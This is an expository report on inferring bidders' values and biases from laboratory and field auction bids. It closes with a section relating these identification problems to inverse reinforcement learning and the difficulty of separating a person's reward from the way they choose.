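The difficulty is finding r. Bajari and Hortacsu's method relies on everyone's values coming from the same distribution. Any two students' median bids then correspond to the same value, as do their bids at any other percentile, so any difference between those bids must come from different attitudes to risk. The resulting estimates of r were as high as 3.69 with three bidders and 4.24 with six. Any r above 1 is absurd here, because the formula then puts the value below the bid. Bajari and Hortacsu therefore set r to 0.5 for everyone, a typical figure from earlier experiments.

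The learning model assumes that each student is risk neutral and estimates his chance of winning from the bids he has already seen. The experimenters wrote all bids on a blackboard after each auction, so an analyst can reconstruct what each student knew.

To fit the quantal response model, Bajari and Hortacsu assumed that values were spread evenly between two unknown limits, and looked for the limits and precision that made the bids most likely. The true values were evenly spread, which should have helped, but the estimated range was $2.31 to $38.12 with three bidders and $8.44 to $31.21 with six. Against five rivals, a bid below $10 wins less than 1% of the time, so all such bids earn almost nothing. The logit rule therefore makes them about equally likely for someone with a low value, which makes it hard to infer a bidder's value from a low bid.

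The table compares the inferred and true shares of values below each dollar amount, with gaps in percentage points. Bajari and Hortacsu did not calculate the largest gap for quantal response.

| Assumed model | Average gap, 3 bidders | Average gap, 6 bidders | Largest gap, 3 bidders | Largest gap, 6 bidders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral equilibrium | 10.7 | 3.9 | 18.0 | 5.1 |
| Risk-neutral, differing bidders | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 8.2 |
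| Risk-averse, r set to 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| Learning from past bids | 13.2 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 7.8 |
| Quantal response | 11.8 | 10.5 | – | – |

Risk aversion gives the smallest average gap in both group sizes. Some of its advantage over ordinary risk-neutral equilibrium may come from the separate bid distributions, which Bajari and Hortacsu also used here. The version with differing bidders does better on the largest gap with three bidders, and ordinary risk-neutral equilibrium does better with six. All these figures compare whole distributions, so a model could score well while overestimating some students' values and underestimating others'.

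### Why noise helps the fit but not the values

Bajari and Hortacsu also tried to combine quantal response with risk aversion, as Goeree and colleagues had done, and found the fit "extremely poor". Goeree and colleagues had used the assigned values as data, so they needed to estimate only noise and risk aversion. An analyst who does not know the values can explain a high bid by a high value, risk aversion or an error.

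An analyst who sees only one kind of auction cannot tell from the bids whether people make errors, because he can choose values that make each bid optimal for a risk-neutral bidder. Bajari and Hortacsu could estimate noise only because the same students bid in groups of two different sizes, with values drawn from the same distribution in both.

The two group sizes also count against the logit account of these errors. Compared with bidding the equilibrium amount, the students' bids cost them an average of $0.36 per auction with three bidders and $0.05 with six. The logit model assumes that people make an error more often when it costs less, so bids should have been further from equilibrium with six bidders. Instead, the average distance fell from $2.55 to $0.94. Overbidding by a given amount costs more with six bidders, which could explain why there was less of it, but then underbidding should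 have become more common. Bajari and Hortacsu found no such pattern.

### From the 2003 verdict to the 2005 one

In their 2003 working paper, Bajari and Hortacsu said that if they had to choose one model, it would probably be the risk-neutral one with differing bidders. In the version published in 2005, they favour risk aversion. The change is smaller than it looks, because risk aversion already had the smallest average gaps in 2003. Its drawback was that its r came from other experiments, which an analyst of real auctions might not be able to rely on. Rezende, who worked with the same bids, cites a 2004 draft in which Bajari and Hortacsu already favoured risk aversion.

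The objection to the borrowed r was serious, because setting r to 0.5 gave the risk-averse model almost exactly the number that an analyst who knew the true values would have chosen. When Bajari and Hortacsu estimated r from the bids and the true values together, the average across the 18 students was 0.53 with three bidders.

An analyst can avoid borrowing r if he sees similar people bid under different amounts of competition. In the rough calculation above, a student with a value of $20 bids $16.30 against two rivals and $17.40 against five. The value is the same in both cases, so

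16.30 + (1 − r) × 8.15 = 17.40 + (1 − r) × 3.48.

This gives an r of about 0.76 and a value of about $18.20. The value estimate is 9% too low, which is less accurate than the estimate using the borrowed r but much closer than the $24.50 that risk neutrality implies for the three-bidder auction.

### Later checks on known values

*Are Estimates of Asymmetric First-Price Auction Models Credible?* (Chernomaz and Yoshimoto, 2014) used a similar change in competition to estimate risk aversion and values together. The data came from auctions that Chernomaz had run with students at Ohio State University. Each round began with three bidders, whose values ranged from $0 to $18.75. Two of them then bid jointly, using the higher of their two values. The third bidder's value stayed the same, but he now faced one stronger rival instead of two ordinary ones, so any change in his bid had to come from the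 change in competition.

Chernomaz and Yoshimoto found that assuming risk neutrality again inflated the estimated values. Allowing for risk aversion made the estimates noticeably more accurate, and a flexible form of risk aversion with some restrictions on its shape worked best. With the more advanced risk-averse models, a statistical test could not distinguish the estimated values from the true ones. This does not show that they were equal, especially since the samples were fairly small. But the result supports Bajari and Hortacsu's published conclusion without relying on an r taken from elsewhere.

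Level-k thinking has done less well in private-value auctions designed to distinguish it from equilibrium. Rasooly used an all-pay auction, in which everyone pays his bid whether or not he wins. Suppose values and bids are whole numbers from 0 to 15, and an L1 bidder expects a single rival to bid at random. Raising his bid by 1 costs him 1 for certain and raises his chance of winning by 1/16, which is worth at most 15/16 to him. He therefore bids 0 whatever his value, and more rivals would make bidding even less attractive. An L2 bidder bids 1 for most values to beat the L1 bidder, and an L3 bidder usually bids 2. In equilibrium, bidders with high values bid much more than this.

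Rasooly's subjects bid far above the level-k predictions, and equilibrium predicted their bids substantially better. The same was true in a first-price auction with a known chance that a bid would be cancelled. Level-k could match the bids only if typical subjects reasoned at levels of 30 to 35, which is implausible. Subjects' estimated levels were also almost unrelated to their levels in a simpler game known to prompt level-k reasoning, and they rarely mentioned such reasoning when they explained their bids.

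Rasooly tested predictions of bids and did not try to recover values, but the failure matters for both. An analyst who assumed that everyone in the all-pay example was an L1, L2 or L3 could assign a value to a bid of 6 only by treating the bid as an error. The results do not rule out level-k thinking in common-value auctions, where it fitted some sets of bids better than cursed equilibrium did. But they mean that level-k outperforming QRE in Crawford and Iriberri's study is weak evidence that bidders in private-value auctions think this way.

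### The same value from different tastes and mistakes

Even when risk aversion leads to the right values, bidders may not be risk averse. Take the risk-averse formula with r = 0.5, which halves G/g. Several other assumptions halve it too:

- The bidder is risk neutral but squares the probability of winning, as in the 2002 experiment's alternative explanation.
- He knows how often his bid wins but thinks that a higher bid would raise this chance twice as fast as it really does.
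- He expects to regret losing at a price below his value, and a dollar of missed profit hurts him as much as a dollar of actual profit pleases him.

These bidders all bid the same amount for an object of the same value. In the example from the start of this report, where the only rival's bids are spread evenly between 0 and 50, an analyst who adopts any of these assumptions infers a value of 45, rather than 60, from a bid of 30. He can therefore get the value right without knowing whether the bidder has an unusual taste or is making a mistake.

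Rezende considered whether it is a mistake. He assumed that the Houston students were risk neutral and compared three kinds of error, each of which would distort an analyst's estimates of values in a different pattern. If students misjudge the value itself, the analyst's error can be equally large in dollars at every bid. If they choose imprecisely, the analyst's error can be largest at low bids, where little is at stake. If they misjudge how fast a higher bid raises their chance of winning, the analyst's error grows in proportion to the bid. With three bidders, Rezende's statistical tests rejected the first two patterns but not the third.

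That makes mistaken beliefs a serious rival to risk aversion, but not a better explanation, since a constant r produces the same proportional pattern. The beliefs would also have to be quite wrong. Rezende's estimate covers about nine in ten of the three-bidder bids only if it allows for students who exaggerate the effect of a higher bid as much as fivefold. Not every kind of false belief works, either, since the learning model, in which students rely on the bids they have seen, gave some of the worst estimates of their values.

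Haruvy, Heinrich and Walker (2022) found evidence of both distorted probabilities and risk aversion in first-price auctions against a computer. But many bids fitted neither theory, even allowing for noise. They suggest that cues in the auction may influence how much bidders value the object.

If r measures a real taste, it should stay about the same when a person bids in a different auction. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, found some support for this. Their estimates were stable across several simple games and close to those from auctions and from choices between lotteries. But among the Houston students, the average r fell from 0.53 with three bidders to 0.22 with six, although each student named both bids at the same time and for the same value. Bajari and Hortacsu note that attitudes to risk might depend on the size of the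 profit at stake, which is smaller with six bidders. *Structural Inferences from First-Price Auction Experiments* adds to the doubt by finding that equilibrium with a different constant r for each bidder did not consistently explain overbidding, and that the experimental procedure may have affected how people bid.

One of the Houston students bid about 90% of his assigned value against two rivals. Bajari and Hortacsu's risk-neutral estimates put his value about 23% above the assigned one, as though he got a considerable thrill from winning. If he got no such thrill, the same bids and his true values imply that he was risk averse, with an r of about 0.77. The experimenter knows how much money was at stake for him, but cannot tell from these bids whether he got a thrill from winning, was risk averse, or misjudged the competition.

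Some analysts avoid choosing among these explanations. Grundl and Zhu (2019), in *Robust Inference in First-Price Auctions*, note that no standard alternative to risk-neutral equilibrium has emerged. They rely only on the experimental finding that people overbid, and use it to bound the values. In a simple version, the analyst assumes that nobody bids more than the object is worth to him or less than a risk-neutral bidder would. The value then lies between b and b + G/g. If a student in the three-bidder auction bids $20, the analyst can conclude that the object is worth between $20 and $30 to him. The range is wide, but it holds whether he is risk averse, fears regret or overestimates how much a higher bid would help him.

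## What further data or assumptions can separate a mistake from a preference?

An analyst can compare auctions in which winning should lower a bidder's estimate of the item's value by different amounts. This separates a failure to make that adjustment from a taste for winning, but only if both stay the same across the auctions. Even then, the comparison isolates only that one mistake and does not separate the other causes of high bids from one another.

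Within one auction setting, any cursedness χ fits the bids if the analyst pairs it with the right taste c. But the full value adjustment, A = a(N − 2)/(2N), depends on the number of bidders, N, and the spread of signals, a, while the taste presumably depends on neither.

### Changing the number of bidders

Take the six bidders who always bid their signals in the second-price auction with a = 24, and put them in groups of three. A falls from 8 to 4. The table starts from the taste that each model inferred from the original bids and predicts what the same people would bid in other settings. (It assumes, as before, that an L2 bidder thinks his rivals share his taste.)

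| Assumed model | Inferred taste (c) | Bid with N = 3 | Bid with N = 2 | Bid with N = 6, a = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 8 | x + 4 | x + 8 | x + 4 |
| Half-cursed (χ = 0.5) | 4 | x + 2 | x + 4 | x + 2 |
| Fully cursed or random L1 | 0 | x | x | x |
| Random L2 | 9.6 | x + 3.6 | x + 9.6 | x + 4.8 |

A bidder who adjusts fully raises his bid by 4 in the smaller group, because beating two rivals is weaker evidence that his signal was too high than beating five. A fully cursed bidder makes no adjustment in either group, so his bid stays the same. With two bidders the adjustment A is zero, and everyone bids his signal plus his taste c, so the bids reveal c directly.

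If the cursed model is right, bids from two group sizes are enough to find both χ and c. Suppose bids rise from x with six bidders to x + 1 with three. Full adjustment would have raised them by 4, so bidders made only a quarter of the full adjustment, which gives χ = 0.75 and c = 2.

Bids at two group sizes are not enough to tell whether the model is right. The L2 bidder in the table bids x with six bidders and x + 3.6 with three, and a cursed bidder with χ = 0.1 and a taste of 7.2 would bid the same amounts. Their bids differ only in the two-bidder auction, where the L2 bidder bids x + 9.6 and the cursed bidder bids x + 7.2.

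Halving the spread of the signals also halves A, as the last column shows. An experimenter could instead announce the object's true value, after which everyone should bid that value plus c. Another test is to double what each experimental dollar pays. If the pleasure of winning is worth a fixed amount of real money, it is then worth half as many experimental dollars, so in the original auction the bidder with a taste of 8 would lower the bid to x − 4, while the fully cursed bidder would still bid x.

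### What has to stay fixed

All of these tests rest on an exclusion restriction, an assumption that whatever the analyst changes affects bids through one channel and not another. Here the assumption is that the number of bidders can change what winning reveals, but not how much people enjoy winning or how cursed they are.

The taste for winning could easily vary with group size, since beating five people may be more fun than beating two. Suppose a bidder adjusts fully for the winner's curse but has a taste for winning of 8 in groups of six and 4 in groups of three. He bids his signal in both, just as a fully cursed bidder with no taste for winning would.

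Outside the laboratory, bidders choose which auctions to enter, which creates a further problem. If promising oil tracts attract more companies, bids will rise with the number of bidders for a reason unrelated to χ or c. Random assignment to groups removes this problem but not the previous one.

The estimate of c also includes more than a taste for winning. A bidder who misunderstands the second-price payment rule, as some subjects in private-value auctions may do, would bid above his signal in the two-bidder auction too. Brocas, Carrillo and Castro, in *Second-Price Common Value Auctions with Uncertainty*, varied how much of the value was known to one bidder, to both or to neither. In every version, their subjects overbid by more than the standard winner's curse predicts. In a two-parameter model, the excess would count as a taste for winning, whatever its cause.

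### What bidders did when the auction changed

In second-price auctions, the evidence points towards cursedness. Kagel and colleagues found that bids did not fall as rivals were added. A fixed taste cannot explain this, because it would raise bids in small and large groups alike, and bids would still fall as predicted when rivals were added.

The test runs the other way in a first-price auction. There the bid is

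b(x) = x − a/2 + c + χA,

so without cursedness bids should not change with N, and with it they should rise. Kagel and Levin report that experienced subjects' individual bids did rise with the number of rivals. Profits tell a similar story. In groups of three or four, winners earned $3.16 less than in equilibrium, and in groups of six or seven $5.36 less. If a fixed taste were the whole explanation, the two shortfalls should be equal. (Random error could also widen the gap, because a larger group is more likely to contain one wild bid, but that would not raise the typical bid.)

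The same formula gives an implausibly strong taste for winning for Christensen's students in Bergen, who bid in first-price auctions with a = 50 kroner. His estimates of χ imply that they bid about 5.8 kroner below their signals in groups of four and 3.8 below in groups of eight. Between the two group sizes, A rose by 6.25 kroner and bids rose by only 2, which gives a χ of about 0.3 and a taste for winning of about 15 kroner. The average profit from winning a four-bidder auction in equilibrium is only 10 kroner.

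Habit is a more likely explanation. Someone who always bids 5 kroner below his signal does not respond to N, and in a first-price auction the formula gives him no cursedness and a taste of 20 kroner. In a second-price auction, someone who always bids his signal doesn't respond to N either, but the formula gives him full cursedness and no taste. Changing the spread would reveal the first habit. If a fell from 50 to 25, an uncursed bidder with a fixed taste would bid 12.5 kroner more, while the habitual bidder would bid the same as before.

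### Releasing information

Kagel and Levin also announced the lowest signal in some auctions. In equilibrium this should raise the seller's revenue. Each bidder bids as though his own signal were the highest, so for most of them the lowest signal is higher than they had assumed, and they raise their bids. The bidder who does hold the highest signal gets no such encouragement, but has to bid more to stay ahead of the others.

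A cursed bidder with the highest signal has overestimated the object's value, and the announcement lowers his bid. In groups of three or four, revenue rose by 38% of the predicted amount. In groups of six or seven, it fell by $1.79 per auction, although equilibrium predicted a rise of $1.78. A fixed preference adds the same amount to every bid before and after the announcement, so it cannot turn the predicted rise in revenue into a fall.

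Kagel and Levin later conceded that their 1986 prediction was wrong because they had not required the holder of the lowest signal to bid that signal. Without this rule, the equilibrium is much more complicated. The corrected prediction is an even larger rise, so the failure remains.

Offshore oil leases may offer a parallel. On a "drainage" tract, next to one where a company has already found oil, that company knows more than its rivals. Standard theory implies that the rivals should earn less than they would if everyone were equally ignorant. In early sales, however, they earned more than bidders did on unexplored "wildcat" tracts. Information from the neighbouring discovery may have reduced the winner's curse. The main competing explanation is that companies accepted lower returns on wildcat tracts because a discovery there would give them private information about the surrounding tracts.

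### Does overbidding survive feedback?

Overbidding that fades with feedback is more likely to have been a mistake. A bidder who overpays by mistake can learn from his losses, whereas one who overpays for the pleasure of winning already knows that winning costs him money.

Much of the winner's curse fades with experience. Kagel and Levin (1989), in *First-Price Common Value Auctions*, found that bidders lost money at first but later made a profit on average, though far less than in equilibrium. In Kagel and Levin (1999), *Common Value Auctions with Insider Information*, one bidder knew more about the object than the rest. Beginners suffered the curse about as badly as they did without an insider, but "super-experienced" bidders had largely overcome it and responded to changes in the auction as equilibrium predicts.

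Part of the early improvement was selection, because the worst overbidders went bankrupt and left. An average can improve this way without anybody learning, so to measure learning the analyst has to follow the same people over time.

Those who did learn seem to have learned how much to bid in a particular setting more than the principle behind it. Kagel and Levin's experienced subjects, who made money in small groups, had not learned to adjust their bids more in larger ones. In English auctions, experienced bidders reached almost the equilibrium prices by using a simple rule of thumb, without processing the information as the theory requires. An analyst who studied such bidders in a familiar setting would estimate a χ near zero, but that estimate might not hold in an unfamiliar one.

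A decline in overbidding favours a mistake, particularly when the same person's bids fall after losses, although a taste can also fade if the thrill of winning wears off. Persistent overbidding is much weaker evidence of a taste than a decline is of a mistake. Turocy and Cason's first-price bidders were as cursed in their last twenty auctions as in their first twenty, and nothing suggests that they enjoyed overbidding.

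### What the identification theorems assume

An identification theorem states conditions under which unlimited data would determine the unknowns. Several such theorems now cover bidders who may be mistaken, and each adds an exclusion restriction or an assumption that serves the same purpose.

Grundl and Zhu (2015), in *Identification of First-Price Auctions With Biased Beliefs*, study private-value auctions in which bidders may be wrong about how rivals' values are distributed. They show that changes in the number of bidders can reveal both the true values and the mistaken belief, as long as neither the values nor the beliefs about them change with the number of bidders.

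In one example, values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, but bidders overestimate their rivals' values: they put the chance that a rival's value is below v at (v/100)² instead of v/100. A bidder with a value of 60 therefore bids 40 against one rival and 48 against two. An analyst who assumes correct beliefs and risk neutrality applies value = b + G/g and infers 80 from the first bid and 72 from the second. The bidder's value is the same in both auctions, so at least one of these assumptions is false. Halving G/g gives the true value of 60 in both auctions.

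But a bidder with correct beliefs and risk aversion of r = 0.5 would also bid 40 and 48, and would match the mistaken bidder at every other group size. Against one rival, bidding 30 instead of 40 would raise the mistaken bidder's average profit from 12 to 13.5, so he would benefit from learning the facts. The risk-averse bidder already knows them and prefers to bid 40.

*Identification and Estimation of Risk Aversion in First-Price Auctions* (2016) uses the same variation in the number of bidders to estimate risk aversion. Whether an analyst infers a mistake or a preference from this variation depends on which of the two the analyst ruled out beforehand.

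To allow for both at once, Grundl and Zhu also need the volume of goods on sale to vary. A larger lot puts more money at risk without necessarily changing what bidders believe about each other. Even that variation would not help in the example, because with a constant r the size of the lot multiplies the expected utility of every bid by the same factor and so does not change the best bid per unit. When Grundl and Zhu applied their method to data, they could not reject the hypothesis that bidders' beliefs were correct.

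Level-k models pose a different problem because the analyst does not know which bidders are L1s and which are L2s. An (2017), in *Identification of first-price auctions with non-equilibrium beliefs*, treats each bid as a noisy measurement of the bidder's level. If a bidder keeps the same level across several auctions and draws a fresh value in each, his level is what his bids have in common. After separating the types, the analyst can calculate an L2's value from the usual formula, taking G and g from the bids of L1s, because an L2 believes his rivals are L1s. Applying the method to US Forest Service timber auctions, An found signs that bidders' beliefs differ. The method assumes that a person's level is stable, but Rasooly's experiment gives reason to doubt this, since subjects' levels in auctions were almost unrelated to their levels in another game.

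Gillen had studied timber auctions earlier, in a 2010 dissertation. *Round Bidding in Auctions* (van Oldeniel, Snyder and Soetevent, 2025) describes his method as fixing the proportions of L1, L2 and equilibrium bidders in advance. This makes identification possible by assuming the proportions, which are part of what the analysis is meant to find.

Another way to separate a mistake from a preference is to learn some of the players' beliefs from another source. Aguirregabiria and Magesan, in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, show that a standard exclusion restriction lets researchers test whether players' beliefs are correct. Going beyond that test also requires reliable estimates of what players believe in at least a few situations.

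### Common values without mistakes

For common-value auctions, the positive results mostly assume that bidders don't make the mistake. Even in equilibrium, b + G/g recovers only v(x,x), and the analyst doesn't know how v(x,x) relates to the signal x. *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Pure Common Value Auction Models* (He, 2015) studies a class of models in which the joint distribution of signals determines this relation. The analyst can then use bids to recover the distribution of signals and what the seller and the bidders would earn under any minimum price. The method needs no exclusion restriction, but it does assume that bidders are risk-neutral and in equilibrium. Applied to offshore wildcat leases, it implies that the best minimum prices would have raised government revenue by 15%, or $246 million, compared with 6.8% for minimum prices chosen using a private-value model.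 Both figures would be wrong if the companies were cursed.

Records of what each oil tract eventually produced provide a check that bids alone cannot. Athey and Haile describe a study by Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter that combined bids on oil leases with the later market value of the minerals. The study found that the inference from winning mattered a lot in money terms and that companies' bids took it into account. This is evidence against severe cursedness among those companies, and laboratory results about students cannot substitute for it.

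Researchers can also use the number of bidders to test whether an auction has common values. Haile, Hong and Shum, whose work Athey and Haile also discuss, look for the extra caution that rational bidders show in common-value auctions when they face more rivals, because winning against more rivals is worse news about the value. Their preliminary results suggested that common values may not matter much for some timber contracts. But fully cursed bidders don't show this caution, so the test can't distinguish a common-value auction in which all bidders are fully cursed from a private-value auction.

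### Bounds instead of a single answer

An analyst who doesn't trust any of these restrictions can settle for the range from Grundl and Zhu's 2019 paper, which runs from the bid, b, to the standard estimate, b + G/g. Their main result is that the standard estimate is still an upper limit on a private value, provided that nobody bids less than the best risk-neutral response to his rivals' actual bids. The limit holds whatever causes the overbidding, even if the cause differs from bidder to bidder.

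Changes in the number of bidders narrow the range of possible values. For the Houston student with a value of $20, the range is $16.30 to $24.50 against two rivals and $17.40 to $20.90 against five. The value must lie in both ranges, so it is between $17.40 and $20.90.

This again assumes that values don't depend on the number of bidders. If larger auctions might attract bidders with higher values, Grundl and Zhu can still use part of the information: smaller auctions can raise the lower limit, and larger ones can reduce the upper limit.

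In the Houston data nobody bid above his value, but 8% of the three-bidder bids and 28% of the six-bidder bids fell below the best risk-neutral response, contrary to the assumption. The estimated bounds still contained the true distribution of values. In one of Grundl and Zhu's simulations with overbidding, the bounds also rule out the minimum price that the standard method gives as best for the seller.

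The bounds do not determine whether the bidder is risk averse or mistaken, but the same approach can address that question if we relax the restriction that c is fixed. Suppose the bidders in the constructed second-price example bid their signals both in groups of six and in groups of three. If their taste for winning is fixed, it must be zero, and they must be fully cursed. If the taste can instead be up to 1 higher in the larger group, they can make at most a quarter of the full adjustment, because full adjustment would change bids by 4 between the two groups. Then χ is at least 0.75, the taste in the larger group is at most 2, and winners there lose between 3.14 and 5.14 on average. Bids from groups of six alone allowed anything from a loss of 5.14 to a gain of 2.86. An analyst can therefore conclude that these winners are worse off by assuming only that tastes don't vary much between the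 groups.

### A field estimate: bidding in round numbers

Van Oldeniel and colleagues estimated a bias and its cost together, using 678,449 auctions on a Dutch website that sells concert tickets, hotel stays, headphones and other items. Bids had to be in whole euros. Multiples of five are 20% of whole numbers but made up 31% of bids. Winning bids at multiples of five were about €1 to €2 higher than other winning bids for the same item.

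The same inference problem arises in this private-value setting, although the bias is not the winner's curse. The share of round bids does not directly give the share of biased bidders, because unbiased bidders sometimes bid a multiple of five, and bidders who round up win more often than those who round down.

The study therefore models the last five seconds, when most auctions are won and nobody has time to respond, as a first-price sealed-bid auction. Some bidders can bid only multiples of five, and the rest can bid any whole number. Everyone's value comes from the same gamma distribution, which is smooth. These assumptions make it possible to separate bias from values. A smooth distribution of values would not by itself produce a spike at every multiple of five, so the model attributes the spikes to biased bidders and the overall shape of the bids to values.

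Van Oldeniel and colleagues fitted the model separately to 100 frequently sold items. For the median item, 21% of bidders were biased, and the bias cost them 9.3% of their expected surplus, the average gain from taking part. For most items, the estimates ranged from 10% to 36% of bidders and from 4% to 20% of surplus. The loss is small in money, since taking part was worth only about €2.50 on average.

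A bidder who can bid only multiples of five behaves exactly like one who hates all other numbers. The model's calculation of surplus leaves out that hatred, so the calculated loss is a real loss only if we assume that bidders don't care whether an amount is round. If some people do prefer to pay round amounts, they lose nothing by bidding them.

The timing of round bids might help show whether bidders like paying round amounts or round to save effort. A liking for round payments should matter most in the final seconds, when a bidder will probably have to pay what he bids. Rounding to save effort should be less common then, because the bid matters more. Multiples of five were 82% more common than ordinary numbers in the final seconds and 99% more common before. That drop fits saving effort better, but it is small compared with the statistical uncertainty.

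Changes with experience are stronger evidence of a mistake. The most experienced quarter of bidders won with multiples of five less often than the least experienced quarter, by 6.7 percentage points. Part of that gap arises because bidders who stay on the site differ from those who leave. Among the same bidders followed over time, the share of winning bids that were multiples of five fell by 3.8 points, and winning bids for the same item fell by more than €1. Bidders who simply liked round numbers would have had less reason to change, although some may have kept that preference and learned what it cost them.

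## What does the case show about learning rewards from behaviour?

A program can predict people's choices perfectly and still be wrong about what they want, because an error about how they choose can offset an error about their goals. In the auction, this happens with only two unknowns, a taste for winning and a degree of cursedness. General theorems show that the errors can be much larger, though some of these larger errors require payoffs far stranger than a taste for winning.

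In reinforcement learning, a program is given a reward function, which scores outcomes, and learns to behave in ways that score well. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces two motives for this to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell: to model how people and animals learn, and to build programs that perform well at a task. A false reward function is good enough for a program that only has to imitate an expert, as long as it leads to the right behaviour, but not for a program that is supposed to find out what somebody wants.

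Inverse game theory means learning rewards from the behaviour of several players in a game. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) counts econometric research on bidders' valuations as part of it, so an analyst who infers valuations from bids is already doing inverse game theory. The terms used in the two fields correspond as follows.

| In the auction | In inverse reinforcement learning |
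|---|---|
| Signal | State |
| Bid | Action |
| Rule that gives a bid for each signal | Policy |
| Monetary profit plus the taste c | Reward |
| How a bid affects winning, the price and the value of what one wins | Transition function |
| Cursedness χ, level of thinking, precision λ | Parts of the planner |

A planner is whatever turns a reward into behaviour, and this report has called an assumed planner a behavioural model. Most programs assume that people choose optimally or by the logit rule, which computer scientists call Boltzmann rationality.

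### Splitting behaviour into a reward and a planner

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. This is because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same behaviour. Without assumptions about the planner, a program therefore cannot learn anything about the reward from the bids, even if it knows exactly how the person would act in every situation.

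The usual remedy in statistics is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails too, because any behaviour has some very simple explanations that nobody would accept. For a bidder who always bids his signal, these include:

- He wants nothing, and bids his signal out of habit.
- He gets a reward for bidding exactly his signal, and always does what rewards him most.
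- He is penalised for bidding exactly his signal, and always does what penalises him most.

Here, an explanation is simpler if a shorter computer program can describe its reward and planner together. Each explanation above needs little more than a description of the bids. A sensible explanation must also specify the person's biases, so it is probably longer. That last step is informal, and all such comparisons depend on the programming language. A related but more robust result is that reversing both the reward and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish someone who pursues a goal well from someone who has the opposite goal and pursues it as badly as possible.

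Simplicity is no more useful in the auction, even after the analyst has ruled out these odd explanations. Equilibrium with a taste of 8 and full cursedness with no taste each set one parameter to zero (χ and c, respectively) and leave the other free, so neither is obviously simpler.

Not knowing the reward also does much less harm in the auction than it can in general. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever a program does without knowing the reward, some reward function makes its regret (how far its policy falls short of the best one) at least half the worst possible. In the constructed example, where six bidders bid their signals, the analyst knows the monetary part of the reward, which limits the regret. Suppose an adviser knows only that one bidder's taste is between 0 and 8. If the bidder bids 9.6 below his signal, his regret is at most 0.40 per auction, which occurs if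 his taste is 8. If he keeps bidding his signal, his regret can reach 0.87, which occurs if his taste is 0. The adviser can therefore recommend the lower bid without knowing which account is true.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a program needs "normative assumptions", their term for assumptions about rewards or planners that observation alone cannot supply. Auction researchers routinely make such assumptions. For example, to rule out a taste for winning in Avery and Kagel's auctions, they must assume that nobody enjoys winning with a low signal and hates it with a high one.

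### Why logit noise does not stand in for a systematic error

Programmers often add logit noise to account for human error, hoping that it will cover whatever mistakes people make. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when this is safe. They ask whether a program with unlimited data will infer a reward that still leads to the right decisions if it assumes one planner and the person uses another.

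If the program assumes optimal choice, any error about how the person chooses can make it misidentify the best policies. If it assumes logit choice, it will still identify them provided that the person takes every action with some probability and is most likely to take the best actions. It will rank all policies correctly only if the person actually follows the logit rule and the program is wrong about nothing except the precision.

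A cursed bidder fails even the weaker condition. Suppose he is fully cursed, has no taste for winning and makes logit errors, while his five rivals bid their signals. He bids his signal most often because he thinks that bid has the highest payoff, but his best bid is 9.6 lower. A program that assumes logit choice with correct beliefs, and can fit any reward, will infer that bidding his signal is best for him, and more data would only strengthen that inference.

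*Human irrationality* (2021) reports a similar result from simulations, in which assuming logit choice for people with other biases did far more harm than the biases themselves. In one example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby small reward because he cannot see a larger one further off. A program that assumes logit choice infers that the two rewards are nearly equal. The auction fits this pattern, because an analyst could read people's taste directly from b = x + c if he knew that everyone was fully cursed, but not knowing this would hinder him.

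Being wrong only about the precision looks harmless by comparison. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that logit choices depend only on precision times reward, so a program that assumes half the true precision infers rewards twice as large, and the ranking of policies stays the same. A careful player with little at stake therefore behaves exactly like a careless one with a lot at stake. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, study this ambiguity in two-player zero-sum games. They prove that the program can recover both the rewards and the precision if it knows the overall size of the rewards, the players do not choose completely at random, and their choices carry enough information to separate the components of the reward.

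In a laboratory auction, the money at stake supplies the missing scale for the payoffs. If an analyst fixes the value of a dollar but assumes the wrong precision, rescaling the payoffs can no longer make up for the error. In the earlier example of a noisy bidder choosing between two bids, the inferred taste was 5.69 − 4.56/λ, where λ is the assumed precision. If the bidder's true precision is 2, his taste is 3.4, but an analyst who assumes 4 infers 4.6, and one who assumes 1 infers 1.1.

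Underestimating the precision therefore does more damage here than overestimating it by the same factor. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the opposite in simulated grid mazes, where it was better to assume the expert was slightly less rational than he was. Which error is safer evidently depends on the task.

### How large can the errors be?

More hopefully, a nearly correct planner might give a nearly correct reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one theorem that counts against this and another that supports it.

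The negative theorem applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as bids of any amount. For any set of observations and any assumed planner, the true planner can be almost identical to the assumed one and the inferred reward still be badly wrong. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and cursedness does not fit the pattern because it shifts bids at every signal.

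The positive theorem adds a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a reward parameter rises, an action that has started to become less likely must not become more likely again, and choices must always respond noticeably to the reward. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/κ) × divergence.

The divergence measures the gap between the true and assumed choice probabilities, and κ measures how sharply choices respond to the reward. A more accurate model of how people choose then gives a tighter bound on the reward error.

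The two-bid example meets the condition if the taste is limited to a plausible range, but the guarantee is weak. Suppose again that the bidder has a precision of 2 and a taste of 3.4, so he bids his signal 33% of the time. An analyst who knew his taste but assumed a precision of 0.8 would predict 43%, a divergence of only 0.02. An analyst who assumed the same precision but had to infer the taste would get 0. The squared error is 11.7, just inside the theorem's limit of about 12.2 but nearly 600 times the divergence. Even a bid equal to the signal wins only one auction in six, so a taste for winning has little effect on which bid he chooses. A slightly wrong model of his choices therefore leads to a large error in the inferred taste.

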